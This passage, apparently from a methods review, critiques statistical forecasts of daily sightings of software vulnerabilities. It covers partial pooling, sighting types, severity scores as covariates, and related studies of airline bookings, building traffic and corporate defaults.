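The researchers took the "five days of data" from records that in some cases ran for years, not specifically from the first five days after publication, so many of the forecasts probably started long after the initial burst. The sequel gives only two illustrations for newly published flaws, and both flaws were 26 days old. The test is strong evidence that pooling helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about how much it helps in a flaw's first week.

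The shared distributions also came from the other flaws' full histories, with no stated cut-off at the forecast date, so a forecast for 2022 could draw on sightings from 2025. The leak is probably small, because averages over many flaws contain little information about any one of them. It could matter more if the number of sources reporting sightings has grown. A stricter test would use only records from before each forecast.

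The flaws were also unusually prominent, so pooling towards their average of 0.45 sightings a day would probably make early forecasts for an ordinary flaw too high.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also tried a fully Bayesian version, which allows for uncertainty about a, b, κ and θ. With 5 days of data, its CRPS was slightly higher, at 0.229 against 0.221. They argue that the forecasts were already too wide, so extra uncertainty made them worse. That explanation is doubtful, because uncertainty about the population should do the most harm when a flaw has little data of its own, yet the gap was larger with 14 days of data, at 0.197 against 0.166.

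Gudavadze's simulations of 400 airline markets help explain where the gain comes from. With 14 days of training data and an average rate of 0.15 bookings, these were the average logarithmic scores (lower is better):

| Method | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| One rate for all markets | 0.585 |
| A separate rate for each market | 0.731 |
| Partial pooling with a fixed, weak prior | 0.530 |
| Partial pooling with a prior estimated from all markets | 0.525 |

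Partial pooling improved on separate rates mostly by not giving quiet markets a rate of almost zero, which even a generic prior achieves. Learning the prior from the other markets added only 0.005. Separate rates had a slightly lower absolute error than partial pooling (0.304 against 0.316), as expected, because that measure favors forecasts of zero. The simulated rates came from a gamma distribution, as the pooled model assumes, so the gain could be smaller in real markets.

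### Pooling by type of sighting

In the sequel, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also used event labels to divide sightings into background mentions, published demonstrations of an attack (proofs of concept) and reports of actual exploitation, then fitted a pooled model to each type.

Pooling again helped for exploitation alone. With 5 days of data, the pooled model had a CRPS of 0.080, against 0.112 for the unpooled model. But adding up the forecasts for the three types predicted total sightings slightly worse than one model of the total did (0.177 against 0.165 with 14 days of data). Separate models are therefore useful when the type matters to the decision, such as whether to patch before an attack.

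Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the correlation between daily counts of proofs of concept and exploitation reports was highest for counts from the same day, at 0.29, and no stronger when proofs of concept came first. They suspect that the report dates are the reason, because many reports come from a US government catalogue that adds flaws in batches. In these data, a daily count of proofs of concept would be a poor covariate for early warning of exploitation, even if attackers do use proofs of concept.

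### Does severity improve the forecasts?

The pooled model in the sequel did not use severity, so its results don't show whether severity helps. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suggest replacing the "near-constant severity score" with covariates that vary more, such as the day of the week and changes in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. The score's lack of variation is a good reason to leave it out of a model for one flaw, but in a pooled model, a score that stays fixed for each flaw can still explain why some flaws are more active than others.

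Gudavadze's model shows how to combine the two. It multiplies each series' own rate by a covariate effect shared across all series, so a new flaw starts near the average for flaws with its score instead of the average for all flaws. Suppose flaws with a score of 5 average 0.3 reports a day, the prior is worth ten days of data and the coefficient is again 0.2. These are the forecasts for two flaws that have had no reports:

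| Quiet days so far | Score of 5 | Score of 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 28 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.2 |

The severity score matters most on the day a flaw is published and matters less as the flaw's own record grows. A fair test of the score would therefore focus on the first days after publication. It would compare the CRPS of the same pooled model fitted with and without the score, using the scores available on each forecast date and flaws left out of the fitting.

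The 2025 sightings study doesn't provide such a test, because it didn't score its forecasts. Studies of other covariates suggest that a better fit to past data is weak evidence of better forecasts. Halliday and Boshnakov modelled the number of people entering and leaving a university building in California every half hour. Their covariates marked weekdays, daytime hours and events in the building. After fitting the models to 4,000 half-hours, they tested them on the next 1,040. These are the total log probabilities of the test data, where higher is better:

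| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Entries and exits independent | −4,184 | −4,190 |
| Entries and exits linked | −4,182 | −4,164 |

The covariates improved the AIC of both models, but on new data they helped only the model that linked entries and exits. Even there, the gain of 18 meant that the observed counts were only about 1.7% more probable in a typical half-hour. Both models already used counts from the previous hour, day and week, which contain much of the same information. A severity score may add more for a new flaw, which has no such history.

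A covariate's effect can also change over time. Agosto and colleagues studied monthly defaults by US industrial firms from 1982 to 2011. None of their financial and economic covariates mattered from 1982 to 1998, but stock market volatility was a strong predictor from 1998 to 2007. From 2007 to 2011, both volatility and an index of future economic activity were strong predictors, and past defaults no longer had a measurable effect. A forecaster who chose covariates using only data from the first period would have left out the ones that mattered most in the financial crisis.
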